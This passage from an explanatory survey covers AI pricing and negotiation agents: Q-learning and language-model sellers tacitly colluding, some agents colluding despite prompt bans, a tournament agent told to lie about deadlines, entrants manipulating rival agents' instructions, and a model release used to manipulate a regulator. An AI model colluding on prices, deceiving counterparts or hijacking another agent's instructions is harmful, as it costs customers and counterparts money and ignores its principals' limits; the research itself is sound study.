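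units. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used this market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) scaled it to 100 customers in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. With prices rounded to the cent, it gives these results:

| Prices | A sells | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | 47 | $22.29 | $22.29 |
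| Both charge $1.92 | 37 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| A charges $1.66, B charges $1.92 | 62 | about $41.20 | about $20 |

If the two shops compete only once, the equilibrium price is $1.47. A single owner of both shops would charge $1.92, the joint-profit price. If the other shop charges $1.92, A's most profitable price is $1.66, which earns A $7.45 more that day than also charging $1.92.

If B answers an undercut by charging $1.47 forever, A gains $7.45 once and loses $11.46 on every later day. Undercutting then doesn't pay if δ is at least 7.45/(7.45 + 11.46), or about 0.39. Even a one-day price war is enough to deter it if δ is above about 0.65. Sellers who change prices daily easily meet both thresholds, because a dollar tomorrow is worth almost as much to them as a dollar today. It is harder for them to settle on a price without talking, because by the folk theorem many other prices can be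 equilibria too.

The higher price costs customers about $39 a day, because they pay more and some stop buying. The sellers gain only $23 of this, and nobody gains the other $16. The outcome is efficient when only the two sellers are counted, but not when customers are included.

### Algorithms that learn to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether simple programs would discover such punishments for themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each a guess at the long-run profit from charging price a in situation s. Here the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 allowed prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. Each period works like this:

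1. The program either tries a random price or charges the one with the highest estimate. At first it always chooses at random, and it does so less and less often over time.
2. It observes its profit and both prices, which make up the next situation, s′.
3. It updates the estimate for the choice it just made:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in s′)

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose δ is 0.95 and both sellers charge $1.92. Each earns $33.75 a day, which is worth 33.75/0.05 = $675 in the long run. A's program also values undercutting at $675, and tries it. A earns $41.20 that day, but B responds with a lower price, and A's program values the new situation at only $630. The new evidence comes to 41.20 + 0.95 × 630 = $639.70. With α at 0.15, the estimate for undercutting falls from $675 to about $670, even though undercutting raised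 A's profit that day.

To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues calculated how much of the possible gain from collusion the programs achieved:

Δ = (average profit − one-shot profit) / (joint-profit maximum − one-shot profit)

In the example, Δ is 0 if both sellers charge $1.47 and 100% if both charge $1.92. Two Q-learning programs reached a Δ between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, Δ averaged 85%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

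The researchers tested whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts, since high prices alone don't prove it. Once the programs had settled, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period and then let it return to its own strategy. The other program cut its price in response, and prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. The forced cut lowered the first program's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the forced cut was small, both programs cut their prices further in the next period, which wouldn't be expected if prices were simply drifting back to where they had settled.

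The programs never learned to punish permanently, because any random experiment would then have trapped both of them in a price war. In about half the runs, each program's strategy was a best response to the other's at the prices they actually charged. The strategies were very rarely subgame-perfect, but the programs still carried out the punishments they had learned.

The programs' prices also determined how the sellers shared the gain. When one seller had lower costs, the less efficient seller got a disproportionately large share, and total profits were further below their maximum than when costs were equal.

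### Strategy or failure to learn?

One objection to these results is that the programs learn slowly. At a typical setting, learning took about 850,000 periods, which is eight years if prices change every five minutes. Prices start to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%. Like the Diplomacy program DORA, each had learned conventions that worked only with its original partner. The new pairs recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

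The results also depend on the market. When a rival entered and left at random, Δ fell below 60%, and many price cuts became profitable. The two sellers in the main experiments also ran the same algorithm, which may make it easier to settle on a price.

The most serious objection is that the programs may have failed to learn that lower prices would be more profitable. A program could undercut its rival a few times early on, while the rival is still choosing at random, earn little by chance, and never test undercutting properly again. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites work by den Boer and colleagues and by Abada and Lambin showing that too little experimentation can produce prices that look collusive. Banchio and Mantegazza traced such prices to the learning rule itself. Asker and colleagues found that the outcome depends on whether an algorithm also learns from what other prices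 would have earned, as regret matching does.

The forced price cuts are good evidence against this objection for Calvano's programs, and so are two further tests. Programs that remembered no past prices, and so couldn't punish, stayed close to the competitive price. When δ was 0.35, too low for even permanent punishment to sustain the joint-profit price, Δ fell to 16%. Rounding prices to the nearest allowed value could account for up to 12 of those 16 points. But these tests don't show that other algorithms keep prices high for the same reason.

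### Language models and the wording of a prompt

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each copy received the last 100 periods of prices, along with its own sales and profits and notes it had written to itself. Neither was given the demand formula or told that its competitor was a program, and they couldn't exchange messages.

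Both main prompts set the goal of the highest long-run profit. The first added that the model "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged riskier experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". A shopkeeper could write either prompt with no intention of colluding, but over 21 runs with each, both led to prices above the competitive level. The second led to an average price of $1.69 and about 55% of the possible gain from collusion. The first led to clearly higher prices and profits close to the joint maximum. When asked, models with the first prompt also answered that lower prices sell more, so the difference didn't come from new information in the second prompt.

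When the two sellers had different prompts, both still charged more than the competitive price. The seller with the second prompt charged less than its rival and earned more.

Fish and colleagues then looked for a cause in the models' notes. Only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences were about price wars, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's plans with a warning about price wars, and had it choose a price again. The warning raised prices by about four cents on average, and plans to undercut lowered them by about the same amount.

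There is less evidence that the models punished undercutting. With the first prompt, when one seller's price was ten cents higher, the other's next price was on average only about one cent higher. With the second prompt, it was about a fifth of a cent higher. If large cuts drew the same response, a seller that dropped its price from $1.92 to $1.66 would face a cut of less than three cents from its rival, far too little to make the move unprofitable. The average may hide harsher responses to large cuts. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have kept prices high to avoid a price war that its rival would not have started.

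When told to prefer earlier profits, the models charged an average of $1.685, almost the same as the $1.689 under the second prompt. Fish and colleagues expected perfectly rational sellers to lower their prices in response. But the models weren't told how much less later profits were worth, and in theory sellers can sustain the joint-profit price at any discount factor δ above 0.39.

In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit was $27.19, which is 43% of the possible gain. This profit is still well above the competitive level, but lower than GPT-4 achieved with either prompt.

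### Markets with different models

Lee tested whether collusion survives when competitors use different models. The experiment used the same kind of market with four sellers, so the one-shot price was $1.33 and the joint-profit price $2.05. Each seller ran one of the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, with reasoning at its lowest setting. There were 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination, including these:

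| Sellers | Share of the possible gain (Δ) | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | $1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | $2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | $1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | $1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 |

As a group, the mixed markets weren't significantly less collusive than the others. The market with one of each model was much less collusive than average, but no individual difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing seven mixtures. So identical algorithms don't seem necessary for high prices, although the choice of models matters a lot.

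Some of these prices were clearly mistakes. GPT sellers often drifted so far above the joint-profit price that they lost customers and earned less than they would have by competing. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at its opening price of $3.00 and made less than half the competitive profit, yet the models described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

The sellers did little to protect even the profitable high prices. After the first 30 periods, Gemini cut its price only 22% of the time when a rival newly undercut it, and Claude only 18%. If three sellers charged $2.05, a fourth that dropped to $1.50 would earn about 70% more for as long as the others kept their prices unchanged. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. Gemini opened with the highest price and kept market prices high, while rivals charging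 a few cents less took more of the profit. Measured against equal shares, those rivals exploited Gemini as well as the customers.

Anthropic's August 2026 study of multiagent systems included a simpler pricing game, in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximise their own profit. Agents that had a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When there was no private channel, agents matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. The agreements are collusion, but the matching is weaker evidence of it, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price under fierce competition. Anthropic doesn't report how the matched prices compared with the competitive level.

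Sellers can also collude by dividing a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models with several products to sell came to specialise in different ones without communicating.

Telling agents not to collude may not stop them. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that sellers could drift into high prices despite warnings when collusion was profitable and nothing in the market prevented it. Lee reports a similar result from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who studied pairs of models that chose quantities instead of prices. An outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, but a ban in the prompt did not.

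### Petrol prices in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied places with two competing stations. Margins rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did. This is consistent with tacit collusion, since one station can't keep prices high alone.

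However, Assad and colleagues couldn't see which stations had bought the software. They inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes, so they may have misclassified some stations. Stations that adopt software may also differ from those that don't. The researchers tried to correct for this by using adoption decisions across whole brands. They also couldn't inspect the algorithms, so the higher margins might have come from simple rules for matching a rival quickly rather than from learned punishments. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay have shown that all sellers' prices can rise merely because some sellers can change prices faster than others. The cost to drivers is the same either way, but a regulator would need a different remedy for each cause.

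### What the law forbids

Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it doesn't forbid high prices that each seller chooses independently. American law requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and European law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. A shopkeeper who sees a rival's price and decides to match it breaks neither law. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues point out in a policy article that using algorithms to carry out collusion need not raise any new legal issue. The law is harder to apply when separate programs learn to keep prices high, because nobody has agreed to do so.

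Recent rules mostly deal with software that competitors share. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It bans using one as part of an anticompetitive agreement or coercing another firm to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. It also makes lawsuits over these practices harder to dismiss early. A New York law in force since December 2025 restricts software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends rents to them. In November 2025, the US Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage, which sells such software, would stop using landlords' current private data to recommend rents to their competitors.

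Sharing software isn't always illegal. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing program, because the licences themselves didn't restrain competition. In California, two shops that separately ask the same language model for prices might count as using a common algorithm, but a plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or coercion. If each shop uses its own program, the new rules add little. The Justice Department still expects firms to understand their software. "'The model did it' is not compliance," one of its officials, Daniel Glad, said in 2026, as quoted by Fish and colleagues.

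Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated market, which they could never do with a human manager. They could force one seller to cut its price and see whether the others retaliate. The Q-learning programs would fail this test, but Lee's Claude and Gemini sellers might pass, because they seldom retaliated even though they kept prices near the joint-profit level. A test based on prices alone would flag those sellers, but also the GPT sellers, which overcharged their customers and earned less as a result.

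## A tournament of 180,000 negotiations between AI agents

Which of Lee's pricing models earned the most depended on the models it competed with. Any claim that one negotiating style is best has the same problem, including the result of the largest test so far. In a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other 180,098 times. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, preprint 2025, published in PNAS 2026) reports that friendly agents did better than ruthless ones, which reminded the researchers of Axelrod's tournaments.

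### How a prompt became an agent

The 278 entrants came from LinkedIn and negotiation courses, and included students, academics and practitioners. They wrote only prompts, and every agent ran on the same small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The organisers built each agent from three pieces of text. In the first, they told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to rely only on the advice that followed. The second described its role and the scenario, and the third was the entrant's prompt.

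Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table, a scenario the entrants hadn't seen. After getting feedback, entrants revised their prompts for the final round, in which each of 197 agents negotiated with every other agent in both roles. Each agent therefore had 392 negotiations in each of three scenarios: the sale of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. In the chair scenario, agents negotiated only the price. The contracts had several issues, so each side could concede on the ones it cared about less, as with the two goods in Albayaydh and Zhao's task.

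The organisers scored four things:

- value claimed, meaning how much the agent got for itself
- value created, meaning how much the two sides got together
- the counterpart's satisfaction, as the other agent rated it afterwards
- efficiency, meaning how few turns the negotiation took

The satisfaction ratings came from language models, though in a separate check they had a correlation of 0.58 with people's ratings.

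### Warm agents got more deals, not better ones

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and separately for dominance (assertiveness and pressing one's own interests), so a prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts by hand, and these ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

The table shows the estimated effect of raising one score from 0 to 100 while the other stays the same. Each estimate is a coefficient from the preprint's appendix multiplied by 100, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets.

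| Outcome | Warmth | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Contract: points earned, all negotiations | +259 (177 to 341) | +29 (−85 to 142) |
| Contract: points earned, deals only | −61 (−87 to −34) | +41 (3 to 80) |
| Contract: value created, all negotiations | +547 (406 to 689) | +32 (−159 to 223) |
| Contract: value created, deals only | +1 (−6 to 9) | −11 (−20 to −3) |
| Price: value claimed, all negotiations | +4.9 (−1.8 to 11.6) | +5.1 (−2.7 to 12.9) |
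| Price: value claimed, deals only | −3.5 (−13.3 to 6.3) | +6.7 (−5.1 to 18.5) |

Warm agents earned fewer points per deal but more points overall, because they reached more deals. For an agent of middling dominance, the regression coefficients imply that going from no warmth to full warmth raises the chance of a deal from about 57% to 73% in contract negotiations and from 55% to 73% in price negotiations. (The warmth coefficients are 0.007 and 0.008, each with a standard error of 0.001.) Dominance had no detectable effect on the chance of a deal.

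Value created depended mostly on whether the two sides reached a deal. Contract deals were worth about 4,300 points to the two sides combined, and typically differed from one another by less than 100. Satisfaction also depended mostly on reaching a deal. In price negotiations, full warmth raised the counterpart's rating by about 0.5 when failed negotiations were included, but by only 0.02 among completed deals, where ratings averaged about 5.7.

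A completely cold agent therefore got terms about 3% better than a completely warm one, but lost more than a fifth of the deals the warm one would have made. If it had lost only one or two in a hundred, the better terms would have outweighed the lost deals.

The preprint's main text appears to use a different set of negotiations and reports stronger evidence on price bargaining, where both warm and dominant agents claimed significantly more value (p = 0.012 and p < 0.001). Warm agents made more deals in both sets of results.

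These results don't prove that warmth caused the deals, because nobody assigned warmth to prompts at random and cold prompts differed from warm ones in other ways. One entry, "Loser", was just an instruction to be the worst negotiator possible. It scored zero for warmth, so its failures made cold prompts look worse. Warmth and dominance together also explained less than 1% of the variation in each outcome.

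### A ruthless agent, a therapist and the winner

The agent "The Art of the Deal" scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance. Its prompt told it to open with extreme demands, lie about deadlines, issue ultimatums and never show weakness. According to MIT Sloan (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value for itself.

"Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt put rapport above everything else and instructed it to ask what the other side wanted and why, then use what it learned to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal". The agent did well at reaching deals, claiming value, creating value and leaving its counterparts satisfied. By the standard of exploitation used so far, a friendly agent can be as exploitative as a rude one.

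The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared before every negotiation. Its prompt made the model reason step by step about its role and objectives, the importance of each issue, the terms at which it would walk away, and the other side's likely goals. It then compared several strategies and kept this analysis hidden from its counterpart. An agent that appears to be the same one earned the most points in the contract negotiations, ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, and ranked second for counterpart satisfaction. People also know to prepare, but few could do it this thoroughly almost 400 times. Some entrants tried to manipulate the other model's instructions, which could win a larger share but led to low counterpart satisfaction.

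### Were the warm agents like Axelrod's nice programs?

In Axelrod's tournaments, a "nice" program never defected first. Defecting changes both players' payoffs, whereas warmth in the MIT competition described how an agent talked. "Mr. Nice Guy" scored 95 for warmth with a prompt that told it to thank its counterpart constantly and, where appropriate, to promise the seller of a table at least ten student customers and then offer $0.

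Niceness also helped for a different reason. Axelrod's programs played each other over many rounds, whereas each MIT negotiation was a one-off, so no agent could later reward good treatment or punish bad treatment. In a one-off negotiation, politeness makes no difference to a responder that maximizes only its own payoff.

The structure of the competition contributed to the warm agents' advantage. Failed deals hurt an agent's results, so keeping a counterpart talking helped, and the final ranking gave credit for satisfied counterparts. Warm agents also asked more questions, which could have helped them find better trades. But they created no more value than other agents in the deals they reached, so this can't explain much of their advantage.

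The remaining explanation is the habits of the agents they met. GPT-4o-mini learned from human writing, in which people often walk out on someone who insults them, and it may have copied this behaviour. It is also possible that ruthless agents drove others away mainly with extreme demands rather than with their tone. Testing this would require giving agents identical offers and varying only the wording around them.

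If habits explain the result, other opponents could reverse it. Thanks and insults wouldn't affect a program that reads only the numbers in an offer. The toughest negotiators would do best against an agent that accepts any deal better than nothing. People might respond better to warmth than GPT-4o-mini did, or distrust it from a machine. One of the researchers, Jared Curhan, told MIT Sloan that people may still need to "act like a human" to negotiate successfully with an AI agent. The competition didn't test that advice because it included no human negotiators.

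### When the move is the choice of agent

A company chooses its negotiating agent before the talks start, and its results depend on both that choice and the agents that others choose. This makes the choice itself a game, which researchers call the meta-game. Each player's moves are the agents it could deploy, and the payoffs are what those agents earn on average against each other.

Suppose two companies each choose a hard or a soft agent to negotiate how to divide $100. Two soft agents split the money evenly. A hard agent gets $70 against a soft one, which gets $30. Two hard agents reach a deal one time in five and split the money evenly when they do, so each averages $10.

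| | Against a hard agent | Against a soft agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hard agent earns | $10 | $70 |
| Soft agent earns | $30 | $50 |

Which agent earns more depends on the share of opponents that are hard. If that share is h, a hard agent averages 10h + 70(1 − h) = 70 − 60h dollars, and a soft agent averages 30h + 50(1 − h) = 50 − 20h dollars. The averages are equal when h is one half, which is the equilibrium mix.

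| Share of hard opponents | Hard agent averages | Soft agent averages |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $58 | $46 |
| 50% | $40 | $40 |
| 80% | $22 | $34 |

At the equilibrium, companies average $40, but each would get $50 if they all chose soft agents. (If only two companies play, there are also two equilibria in which one chooses a hard agent and the other a soft one, as in the game of chicken.) A tournament among these agents would rank soft ones first or last depending on who entered. The 392 negotiations per scenario made the MIT ranking very precise, but only for the population that took part. Among the 157 people who entered both rounds, average warmth fell and dominance rose after the feedback. In the example, a similar shift toward hard agents lowers what both kinds earn, but hard agents lose more, so soft agents move up the ranking.

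The MIT results look more like a version in which soft agents walk out of half of their negotiations with hard agents. Hard agents then average $35 in these negotiations, and soft agents average $15. Soft agents now earn more than hard ones whatever the mix, so hard agents should disappear. Once they have, soft agents earn $50 whether or not they are willing to walk out, so designers have no reason to preserve that willingness. A population that rewards warmth can therefore lose it without anyone losing money, and if more than three sevenths of the agents do, a single hard agent can again average more than $50 by exploiting them.

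### Meta-games with real models

In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025), Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues filled in such a table by having nine variants of language models bargain, along with programs that used reinforcement learning or simple rules. The agents divided items that each side valued differently. The researchers then found the equilibria of the meta-game and measured how efficient and fair the agents were at those equilibria, including whether either side would have preferred the other's share.

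OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of total value and fairness, and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models, although toughness did badly among the MIT agents. The two studies used different tasks and different kinds of toughness, but together they suggest that designers should test agents against deliberately difficult opponents as well as typical ones. Smithline and colleagues also found that adding strategic guidance to the prompts reduced obvious mistakes.

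### A model that matters although nobody uses it

A new model adds a move to the meta-game, and can change the outcome even if nobody chooses that model. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies this effect with data from GLEE, the benchmark that Arnold's agent competed on. It uses about 80,000 games between 13 language models to estimate what each model earns against each other model under different market rules. In the meta-game, Alice and Bob each choose a model, and a regulator chooses the rules, such as whether the agents can exchange messages or know each other's patience.

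In one bargaining example, the regulator wants the fairest division. It works like this:

1. With four models available, the regulator picks rules under which Alice gets 0.49, Bob gets 0.50 and the fairness score is 1.00.
2. Alice releases a fifth model, which Bob may use too. Under the existing rules, Alice would now use it and fairness would fall to 0.976.
3. The regulator finds other rules that give a score of 0.990, and switches to them.
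4. Under the new rules, neither player uses the new model. But Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46.

Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. The new model works as a threat, because the regulator changes the rules to avoid what Alice would otherwise do with it. The changes in fairness are small. For a single deal, a 55–45 split scores 0.990 and a split of roughly 58–42 scores 0.976.

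The researchers simulated 53,079 releases for each combination of game and regulatory goal. Releases often helped one player and hurt the other, and in up to about three in ten of those cases, nobody used the new model. Letting the regulator ban one model as well as change the rules raised that share from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining with a fairness goal, because a release could then change both the rules and the ban. The share eventually fell in most settings when the regulator could ban many models.

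These figures come from a calculation and don't show that any company has manipulated a market in this way. The simulated regulator also reconsiders its rules after each release and switches for even the slightest improvement. A real regulator takes years to change its rules and would probably ignore a gain of 0.014, so it would be harder to manipulate, but it would also keep outdated rules for longer. In the simulations, the old rules were no longer the best after 43% to 53% of releases.

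### Could a mediator improve the choice of agents?

If companies choose agents that leave everyone worse off, a platform could try to influence those choices before the agents meet. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose this and work through several methods. In one of their examples, two companies prefer different message formats for their agents:

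| | Company 2 chooses free language | Company 2 chooses a fixed format |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 chooses free language | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| Company 1 chooses a fixed format | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

If the two companies choose independently, they may end up with different formats. The platform could toss a fair coin and recommend the same format to both. Neither would gain by ignoring the recommendation, and each would average 4. Alternatively, the platform could promise a bonus of 8 to any company that chooses free language while the other chooses the fixed format. Free language is then each company's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it and the platform never has to pay. But Company 2 gets only 3, compared with an average of 4 from the coin toss.

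A platform can also ban options. In another example, two companies choose between expensive and cheap models, and the second can also add a tool that looks up market prices. In equilibrium, both choose cheap models, the second company adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. Banning the tool raises the first company's payoff to 4.62 and lowers the second's to 3.85. The total goes up, but the second company has a small reason to object.

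Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested their proposal on GLEE's bargaining results. Without intervention, Alice would choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob would choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a combined payoff of about 0.073. Limiting both to a selection of Google's Gemini models raised the total by about 11%. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers for the companies if both followed the recommendation, raised it by about 30%. The expected cost of the vouchers was about a third of that gain.

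The platform would need good data to do this. The Gemini restriction worked only because it excluded an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. With that model available, there was a second equilibrium in which both players chose it and did worse than with no restriction. Shapira and colleagues' result on bans is another reason for caution, since the power to restrict models can affect who gains from a release.

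Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that intervention can stifle innovation and take value away from companies that were doing well without it. They suggest requiring that no participant end up worse off, and counting affected outsiders as players too. Counting outsiders, such as customers, would matter a great deal in a market like the one with two competing shops. If a platform recommended pricing agents so as to maximise the shops' combined payoff, it would steer the shops towards the joint-profit price of $1.92, at their customers' expense.

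## Office markets where agents trade for people

In December 2025, Anthropic set up a market where AI agents traded real goods, unlike the made-up chairs and contracts in the MIT competition. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let copies of Claude buy and sell their belongings for them. A second experiment, with books, followed in 2026. The office markets can be used to measure how much a person gains from a better model, which wasn't possible in the MIT competition because all its agents ran on the same one.

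### How the market worked

Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each employee had a budget of $100. Anthropic paid this out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold. The agents traded on Slack, an office chat platform, where they took turns in random order to list an item, bid for someone else's or close a deal. They had no fixed format for offers and never checked with the employees.

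Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Employees learned which market was real, and how the four differed, only after completing a survey. The real market was one of the all-Opus versions, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Counting both buyers and sellers, the average employee took part in about 5.4 deals. Across all four markets, the average price was $20.05 and the median was $12.

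One item was a broken folding bicycle. An employee named Rowan had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and the agent said it had up to $100 for a bike. The seller's agent, running on Opus, suggested $75. Rowan's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. In another market, Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

### Comparing each item with itself

Suppose Opus had sold a ruby for $65 and Haiku had sold a bag of ping-pong balls for $3. The $62 gap would mostly measure the difference between a ruby and ping-pong balls. Anthropic avoided this problem by using fixed effects, which give each item its own baseline price:

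price = item's baseline + market's baseline + s × (1 if Opus sells) + b × (1 if Opus buys) + chance

The estimates of s and b then depend only on how an item's price changed between markets. The bicycle sold for $27 more with Opus as the seller, and a lab-grown ruby sold for $30 more ($65 instead of $35), so averaging these two items alone would give an estimated seller's advantage of about $28.50. But Anthropic chose them as striking examples, and the average effect across the 161 items that sold at least twice was much smaller.

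The same method can compare each employee's results across the two mixed markets. If an employee had Opus in one and Haiku in the other, their belongings and instructions were still the same, so these can't explain a difference in the number of deals. The table shows the estimated effects, with the probability of a gap at least as large arising by chance if the two models were equally good.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Probability by chance |
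|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.1% |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 5.7% |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 3.0% |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 1.5% |

Random assignment makes the first estimate fairly trustworthy. The price estimates are less trustworthy because buyers and sellers were not paired at random. If Opus was better at finding promising buyers, some of its price advantage came from that rather than from haggling. A simpler comparison of the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other put Opus's advantage as a seller at $3.64.

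Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the fixed-effects estimate of the buyer model's effect, which is $2.45. These averages are unadjusted, so much of the gap may come from differences in what the pairs traded.

The two extra deals per person are also hard to interpret. Each item sells only once in each market, so Opus users may have made some deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made. Some deals also aren't worth having, as when one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

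### Tough instructions and unnoticed losses

Employees gave their agents very different instructions. One wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", while another told his agent to start with very low offers. Claude classified the interviews by whether the employee had asked for aggressive bargaining. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic controlled for those higher asking prices, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive sellers were also not significantly more or less likely to sell their items. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, a difference chance could easily explain.

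This null result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The reported probability for buyers (77.8%) implies a margin of error of nearly $4 either way, so an aggressive buyer could have saved $3 an item, more than an Opus buyer did, without the study detecting it. Employees also chose their own instructions, and those who wanted a tough agent may have differed in other ways.

The survey tested whether people could tell that a weaker model had represented them. They rated the fairness of their deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides and each end meant unfair to one side. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference was not statistically significant. Employees also ranked the four markets by what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred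 the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result.

At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so some may well have noticed a disadvantage that the survey was too small to detect. Still, they could compare the results of all four markets side by side, which people can't do in ordinary life. Someone who sold a bicycle for $38 wouldn't know that another agent would have got $65 for it.

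The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and they were trading with colleagues. In a market of strangers and businesses, agents would probably face more manipulation, so a weak agent might cost its owner more than a couple of dollars an item.

### Swapping books without knowing the reader

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed up with a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. Each employee also ranked ten books, so that Anthropic could check whether the agent could predict its owner's preferences. The agents put 61% of the pairs of books in the same order as their owners did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

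Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is a poor basis for trading. Suppose two agents swap books because each thinks its owner will prefer the other's book, and each has a 61% chance of being right:

| Result of the swap | At 61% accuracy | At 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both owners are better off | 37% | 64% |
| One is better off and one worse off | 48% | 32% |
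| Both are worse off | 15% | 4% |

Agents probably make fewer mistakes when one book is much more appealing than the other, so the real results may have been better than this. But better bargaining could not change the figures in the first column. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented.

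Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's results more than its instructions did. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports that the experiment involved 201 employees. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure everyone went home with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a book lower on their list twice as often as the ruthless ones, but the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents running on Opus scored 0.12 higher than those running on Haiku.

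These scores are based on Claude's ranking of the books, not the owner's, so they measure how well an agent got what it thought its owner wanted. At 61% accuracy, of 100 trades that look like improvements to the agent, 61 help the owner and 39 hurt, a net gain of only 22 trades. The benefit of a stronger bargainer to the owner would therefore be much smaller than 0.12, unless the stronger agent also understood the owner better.

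The small gap between ruthless and cooperative agents doesn't mean ruthlessness is harmless, because it comes from a mixed market, where ruthless agents could benefit from the others' willingness to take a worse book. Their advantage could change if everyone gave their agent the same instructions, as with hard and soft agents in the meta-game.

### When the wrong purchase costs more than a bad price

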